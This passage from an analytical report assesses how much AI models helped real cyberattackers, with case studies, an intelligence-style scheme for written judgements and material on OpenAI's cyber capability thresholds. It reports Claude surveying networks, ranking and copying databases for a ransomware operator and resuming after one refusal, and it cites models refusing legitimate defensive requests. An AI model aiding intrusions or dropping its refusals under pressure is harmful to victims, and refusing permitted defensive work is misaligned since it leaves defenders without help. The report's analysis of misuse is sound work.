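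The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, whom Maschmeyer quotes, said that the operational impact "should likely be zero" because existing defences detect open-source tools. The group relied overwhelmingly on such tools, which could explain why most targets kept it out. But an impact of zero is hard to reconcile with the intrusions Anthropic confirmed, unless one rejects its account altogether. The tools a group uses also don't determine how many organisations it can attack at once.

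Others accepted that the campaign happened but disagreed about how much AI had added. In AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, the security researcher Sevan Hayrapet judges the impact marginal for a well-resourced, state-backed group, and expects more uplift once weaker groups can do the same. The security blog mbgsec (2025) describes a "huge" boost at one stage, working out which systems a stolen password opens. Both could be right, since saving a lot of time at one stage may make little difference to a group that could have assigned more people to it.

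#### Anthropic's later changes

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its web page, changing its description of the AI's activity from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The difference matters to anyone using the attack's speed as evidence of uplift, although several requests per second is still faster than a person could work.

According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, the way GTG-1002 worked has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. This fits Hayrapet's expectation that weaker groups would adopt the method. But neither the correction nor this report settles the critics' doubts about the 2025 campaign.

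The baseline for GTG-1002 is high because the group was well resourced, and Anthropic found signs that it passed access to other teams. If Anthropic's account is broadly accurate, AI very probably let the group's staff do more at once. There is no good evidence that AI raised their chance of getting into any particular target.

### The ransomware operator

In August 2026 Gambit described a suspected ransomware operator who had used Claude Code inside six organisations that June. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* lists an Australian energy utility and companies in finance, manufacturing and other industries among the victims. Gambit also linked the operator to two earlier compromises. Gambit could read the operator's conversations with the AI because, according to SOC Prime's *AI Across the Cyber Intrusion Lifecycle* (2026), attackers had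 exposed their own servers by mistake.

Claude helped the operator survey the victims' networks, write malicious scripts and decide which systems were important. At one victim, the operator asked which databases mattered most, and Claude identified the main working database and a store of client documents. Claude then copied two databases for removal at the operator's request, and the operator took one. These records link Claude's work to the theft more directly than a provider's report on preparation usually can.

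#### Access came first

The operator already had access to the systems when Claude ranked those databases, so its advice can't have caused that break-in. Help Net Security also mentions exploitation commands that Claude wrote and ran, but it doesn't credit Claude with getting the operator into any particular company. The six confirmed break-ins therefore can't all be counted as break-ins that AI made possible.

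Gambit attributes the activity, with medium confidence, to someone working with The Gentlemen, a group that supplies ransomware to outside attackers for a share of the proceeds. This suggests a fairly high baseline of capability without AI. Krebs on Security (2026) cites a count by the security company Check Point of at least 332 published victims since mid-2025. Once inside a network, the group typically encrypts all of it within hours. Group-IB, another security company, found that the group held 969 tested passwords for companies' remote-access systems. Someone with one of those passwords may not need an AI model to get in.

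An operator could also have got some of the AI's advice from others in the group. Leaked chats in Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* show members exchanging tools and discussing intrusions in progress. LevelBlue, which also studied the group, thinks it benefits from existing ransomware experience and did not have to build its abilities from scratch.

This baseline is uncertain because it is inferred from the group's record. The attribution could be wrong, the operator could be a newcomer, and AI may already have helped with some of the 332 victims. The group's growth doesn't show what AI contributed. More than 240 of the victims date from 2026, but Check Point says growth is accelerating because affiliates keep 90 per cent of the proceeds instead of the usual 80. That attracts experienced operators from rival groups.

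#### The firewall

At the Australian utility, Claude tried to change the settings of a firewall, the device that controls traffic into and out of a network. Its first attempts failed, and after it tried another method, the firewall became unreachable. The operator's use of AI had harmed the victim, apparently by accident. Such an outage can alert the company's staff or cut the attacker off from the network. Claude also left descriptions and labels in some victims' systems that could have exposed the attack.

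Harm to a victim and uplift to an attacker can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose the operator gets into six companies with or without Claude and, working alone, finds data worth stealing at half of them, which makes three successful thefts. If Claude's advice raises the share to 70 per cent, the expected number rises to 4.2. But if one of Claude's mistakes also locks the operator out of one company before the theft, the expected number is 70 per cent of five, or 3.5. Claude would still have given some uplift, but it would be 0.5 extra thefts instead of 1.2.

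In one intrusion, Claude refused to continue, but the operator later got it to help. The refusal did not end the intrusion, though it may have slowed it.

#### Similar cases that are easy to confuse

Gambit published another ransomware case on 27 August, about an operation called Aurora. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* describes an operator who used the coding agent Cursor against ten target organisations in April and May. It also cites Reuters' count of at least seven confirmed breaches, so the headline's "ten" is not the number of confirmed victims and shouldn't be added to the six organisations in the earlier case.

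The research on the six organisations also covers an unrelated thief known as Zerofot. Zerofot had AI build the main tool for finding exposed passwords and keys, then used the tool to collect 2,975 working ones from 1,742 machines in about seven weeks. AI is more closely connected to this result than to the ransomware break-ins, because the tool it built collected the passwords and keys. How much AI helped still depends on whether Zerofot could have written a similar tool without AI or found an existing one.

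The evidence best supports the view that AI helped the ransomware operator search for valuable data after breaking in. It probably saved some time and may have led to a more damaging theft. There is little reason to credit AI with the six break-ins, and its mistakes leave some doubt about whether it helped the operator overall.

### The cases compared

Claude did similar work inside victims' networks in all three cases, but some attackers could have replaced it more easily than others. GTG-1002 could probably have assigned more people, and the ransomware operator could have asked other members of the group. The same kind of help was worth more to the Monterrey attacker if they worked alone and knew little about OT, but investigators know less about that attacker than about the other two.

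| Question | Monterrey water utility | GTG-1002 | Ransomware operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who observed it? | Gambit and Dragos, from the attacker's files | Anthropic, from activity on Claude | Gambit, from exposed servers and AI conversations |
| Where did AI help? | Mainly inside the office network, then in the attempt on OT | Nearly every stage, after people had chosen the targets | Mainly inside the network, including choosing and copying data |
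| What is confirmed? | Office break-in; the attempt on OT failed | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets, according to Anthropic | Intrusions at six organisations, one stolen database and one unreachable firewall |
| What is the baseline? | Unknown attacker with public tools; no sign of OT knowledge | Well-resourced state group with its own staff | Probably an affiliate of an established gang, with access to tools and advice |
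| What did AI probably change? | Faster work, and a better chance that the attacker would notice the OT | More work and more targets for the same staff | Faster selection of valuable data |
| What remains uncertain? | Whether the attacker needed AI to enter the office network | Whether AI raised the chance of entering any one target | Whether AI helped with the break-ins, and how much its errors cost the operator |
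| How strong is the case for uplift? | Moderate for speed, weaker for reaching OT | Moderate for scale if Anthropic's account is right, weak for success per target | Moderate for the search for data, weak for the break-ins |

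## Writing the judgement and deciding what to do

The freight company's managers have to decide whether to reset every password this week. A report that calls the case for uplift "moderate" or "weak" doesn't help them much. They need to know what the attacker probably gained from the model, what the comparison is with, and how far they can trust the estimate. A written judgement can cover this in six lines:

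| Line | What to write | The freight company's case |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | Who used which model, and how the assessor knows | One account used the provider's model for two weeks, according to the provider's records |
| Stage | When the attacker used the model, and which stage the help was meant for | Used during preparation; the document-copying program was meant for use after a break-in |
| Outcome | What somebody has confirmed, and what nobody could check | No confirmed break-in; the logs cover thirty days and the conversations are two months old |
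| Uplift | The change against a named baseline | Probably a better chance than with search engines and ordinary tools; probably little gain over a downloadable model |
| Confidence | How good the evidence is for each line, and why | High for AI use; low for uplift, because nobody knows the attacker's skill |
| What would change the view | Particular evidence, and which way it would point | Older connection records that match the attacker's servers would point to a break-in |

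Keeping the lines separate stops good evidence for one from making the others look stronger. The uplift line needs an entry for each baseline that readers care about, because readers will assume a baseline if none is given.

### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence analysts also have to report on things they can't observe directly. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets a common standard for how the country's intelligence agencies write their judgements. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203, gives seven levels of likelihood, each with two permitted terms:

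| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A 27 per cent chance that somebody broke into the freight company counts as "unlikely" on this scale. Many readers would find that word reassuring, although the chance is more than one in four. Printing the number next to the term is safer.

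Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how strong the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. An assessor might give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads and an unknown attacker a 50 per cent chance of being a beginner. The assessor should have high confidence in the first estimate because no further research will change it, but low confidence in the second because looking at the attacker's earlier programs could move it to 10 or 90 per cent.

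ODNI tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. For example, some readers would take "we have low confidence that a break-in is unlikely" to mean that a break-in is likely. Two sentences avoid the problem: "A break-in is unlikely (about 27 per cent). Our confidence in this estimate is low because the logs cover only thirty days."

Some combinations of likelihood and confidence make no sense, even when stated in separate sentences. A 2024 paper from the National Intelligence University gives an example with two imaginary countries. An analyst can plausibly judge, with moderate confidence, that one will "probably" invade the other tomorrow. But calling the invasion almost certain with low confidence is nonsensical, because weak evidence can't justify a probability above 95 per cent.

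Judgements about uplift often contain two probabilities that are easy to mix up. In the sentence "The model probably raised the attacker's chance of success from 2 to 3.6 per cent", "probably" describes how likely the claim is to be true, while the percentages describe how likely the attack is to succeed. Uplift can therefore be very likely even when the attack is very unlikely to work.

ODNI also asks analysts to state any assumption an argument depends on and to explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. The freight company's assessor might assume that the attacker is a beginner. If the attacker is a professional, the model may have saved time without making a successful attack much more likely.

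### Three versions of the same case

A journalist in a hurry might write:

> AI enabled an attack on a freight company.

A spokesperson for the provider might prefer:

> AI gave no meaningful help. The model refused some requests, and there was no break-in.

The evidence supports something longer:

> Someone used the provider's model for two weeks to research a freight company and write two programs, one of them for copying documents after a break-in. Nobody has confirmed a break-in, and the company's remaining logs probably wouldn't show one even if it had happened. The model probably saved the attacker time and raised the chance of a successful attack compared with search engines and ordinary attack tools, but it probably added little compared with a downloadable model. Confidence in both comparisons is low because nobody knows how skilled the attacker is or whether the programs worked.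 Older connection records could change the assessment of whether a break-in happened, and earlier programs by the same person could change the assessment of how much the model helped.

The journalist's biggest mistake is the word "enabled", which implies that the attacker had no chance of succeeding without AI. In the supported version, the model "probably saved the attacker time and raised the chance", and the tools the attacker would otherwise have had are named. This version also replaces "an attack" with research and two programs, because nobody knows whether the attacker tried to get in. It replaces "AI" with "the provider's model", because the provider can't tell whether the attacker also used other models.

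The spokesperson's "no" presents a lack of evidence as a finding. "Meaningful" is vague in the same way as "material uplift", because neither term specifies how large the help would have to be. The spokesperson's sentence might be nearly right if it compared the provider's model with a downloadable one, but it makes no comparison. The supported version leaves out the refusals because the uplift depends on the answers the attacker did get, though the refusals could go in the line on AI use.

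The supported version replaces the spokesperson's "there was no break-in" with "nobody has confirmed a break-in". Since that wording alone could still mislead, the supported version also includes the caveat that the remaining logs would probably not show a break-in even if one had happened.

The full version is too long for a headline, but a short one can also be accurate, such as "Hacker used AI to prepare for attack on freight company, no break-in confirmed".

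### When to act on weak evidence

The freight company doesn't need to believe that the uplift is real before it takes a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and real uplift would cost 10 if nobody did anything about it. The units could be thousands or millions of dollars. If p is the chance that the uplift is real, doing nothing has an expected cost of 10p. A precaution that works fully is therefore worthwhile when:

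10p > 1, so p > 10 per cent

Most precautions prevent only part of the harm. If C is the cost of the precaution, L the loss without it and e the share of the loss it prevents, acting is worthwhile when:

p > C ÷ (e × L)

| Share of the loss prevented | Chance of real uplift above which acting is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 10% | Never, since even certain uplift only breaks even |

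An assessor who has found no evidence of uplift might still put its chance at 15 per cent, which is "very unlikely" on ODNI's scale, because the investigation could easily have missed it. At that chance, a fully effective precaution would prevent an expected loss of 1.5 for a cost of 1. The assessor can therefore be right to report "no evidence of uplift" and the company can still be right to act now, because that decision depends on comparing the precaution's cost with the expected loss it would prevent. If the same precaution prevented only half of the loss, it would save 0.75 for a cost of 1, and the company should look for something cheaper or more effective.

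Sometimes it is better to check before acting. Suppose the freight company could settle the question for 0.2 by getting its supplier's older records. At a 15 per cent chance of real uplift, checking first and acting only if necessary has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.35, compared with 1 for acting at once. This assumes that no harm happens during the wait. If 60 per cent of the possible loss of 10 would happen before the answer arrived, waiting would add 0.15 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.9, for a total of 1.25, and acting at once would be cheaper.

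The threshold also depends on who is acting. Installing an overdue update is a small burden for the freight company and protects it from other attackers too, so even a small chance of uplift is reason enough. Withdrawing a model from all its users is a much larger burden for a provider, so it needs a higher probability of uplift or a larger possible loss to justify doing so. The company and the provider can therefore make different decisions even if they accept the same written judgement.

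### OpenAI's High and Critical designations

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models. A model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model has Critical capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general goal.

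Both definitions concern what a model can do, so a model can meet them before any criminal has used it. The framework acknowledges that new risks may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". It also tells OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

#### GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026

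OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. The model had passed the required level in all three of OpenAI's tests: professional hacking challenges, attacks on known kinds of website flaws, and complete attacks on simulated networks.

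Progress was clearest on the simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, although a scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. On the website test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, the score rose only from 87 to 90 per cent, or about three more successes in 102 runs. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability. Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on longer, more realistic scenarios, and the model solved none of them.

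This evidence justifies "treated as High" better than "is High". But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, which presents a precaution as a finding.

#### GPT-6 Astra in August and September

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on expert assessments and preliminary internal tests from the previous few days. It immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

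By 1 September OpenAI had changed its wording, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company now believes Astra meets the Critical threshold. The new evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working exploits. That score is weaker evidence than it appears because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra did much better on it than the company's previous leading model.

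The best evidence came from long trials on real software. OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. In 29 hours, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and took control of the computer running it, though the browser version tested lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

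Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI's published expert trials cover only one browser and one operating system. Generalising from two products to many is therefore a judgement, but a reasonable one because Astra also found flaws in a range of other software.

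None of the three decisions required a confirmed break-in by a criminal. A real break-in did influence some of the precautions that summer. During a test, OpenAI's own agents had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both that incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

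The designations don't measure uplift either, since OpenAI didn't compare attackers with and without these models. The company could therefore take precautions in February 2026 without contradicting its October 2025 finding.

### The cost to defenders

Precautions against attackers can also hinder people who protect systems, because both groups ask about the same flaws and tools. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending networks in a competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 per cent of them, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests about system hardening, which means making a system harder to attack. They also refused a larger share of the requests that said the work was authorised (21.8 per cent) than of those that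 didn't (11.6 per cent).

These rates come from models released in 2024, so they are a poor guide to current models. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, but it also expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might interrupt even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

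A precaution may also rest on a weak signal. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* attributes this at least partly to a report that users could get around the models' safeguards. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

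Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the findings behind the dispute, said they involved requests meant to support defensive work. People familiar with the findings told Axios that the method let Fable write "proofs of concept", which security teams often use to understand and fix flaws. Attackers can use these programs too, so the findings weren't necessarily harmless. But Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, said the problem didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. If he is right, the restrictions may have denied attackers little help that they couldn't get elsewhere, while defenders lost a useful tool.

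The best reply to these objections is that confirmation of harm comes late. Suppose it takes six months to confirm a break-in and trace it to a model. AISI found that downloadable models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. A provider that waited for confirmation might therefore restrict its model just when attackers could download an equally capable one.

This is a good reason to act before anyone confirms harm, but it doesn't justify every precaution. If a restriction costs defenders as much as it costs the provider, the total cost in the earlier example rises from 1 to 2. If the restriction also prevents only half the loss, because some attackers switch models, acting is worthwhile only if the chance of real uplift is above 40 per cent.

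More targeted precautions can keep that threshold lower. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI asked people who often used its riskier cyber functions to verify their identity, instead of withdrawing those functions from everyone. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company sent suspicious requests to a less capable model and expected this to affect a very small share of traffic. A provider that takes this approach should also measure how many legitimate users it slows down, because otherwise it knows only part of the burden it imposes.

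### What to collect next

The freight company's case has gaps that more evidence could fill. Five things are worth recording there and in similar cases:

- **The results of victim notifications.** The provider should record who replied, what they searched and which dates their logs covered. If it warns 20 companies, only five have useful logs and one of those finds a break-in, the result is one in five, not one in 20.
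- **Links between the provider's records and the incident responder's.** A match can connect a banned account to a break-in. RAND has called for a shared database of AI misuse, which could make such matches easier to find.
- **Failed attempts.** Blocked logins and abandoned tools show how often the attacker tried, and nobody can calculate a success rate without them.
- **Time spent.** The conversations show how long each program took with AI. A programmer of similar skill could estimate or, better, test how long it takes without AI, using only search engines and ordinary tools.
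- **A date for reassessment.** Three months is a sensible default when downloadable models improve this quickly. A new model, a ransom demand or the arrival of the supplier's records should trigger an earlier review.

At the review, the assessor should compare the new judgement with the old one and explain any difference, as ODNI requires of intelligence analysts. If the freight company's supplier finds a connection from one of the attacker's servers, the assessor should update the outcome line at once, but leave the uplift line as it was unless the records also show that the attacker used the model's research or programs to get in.
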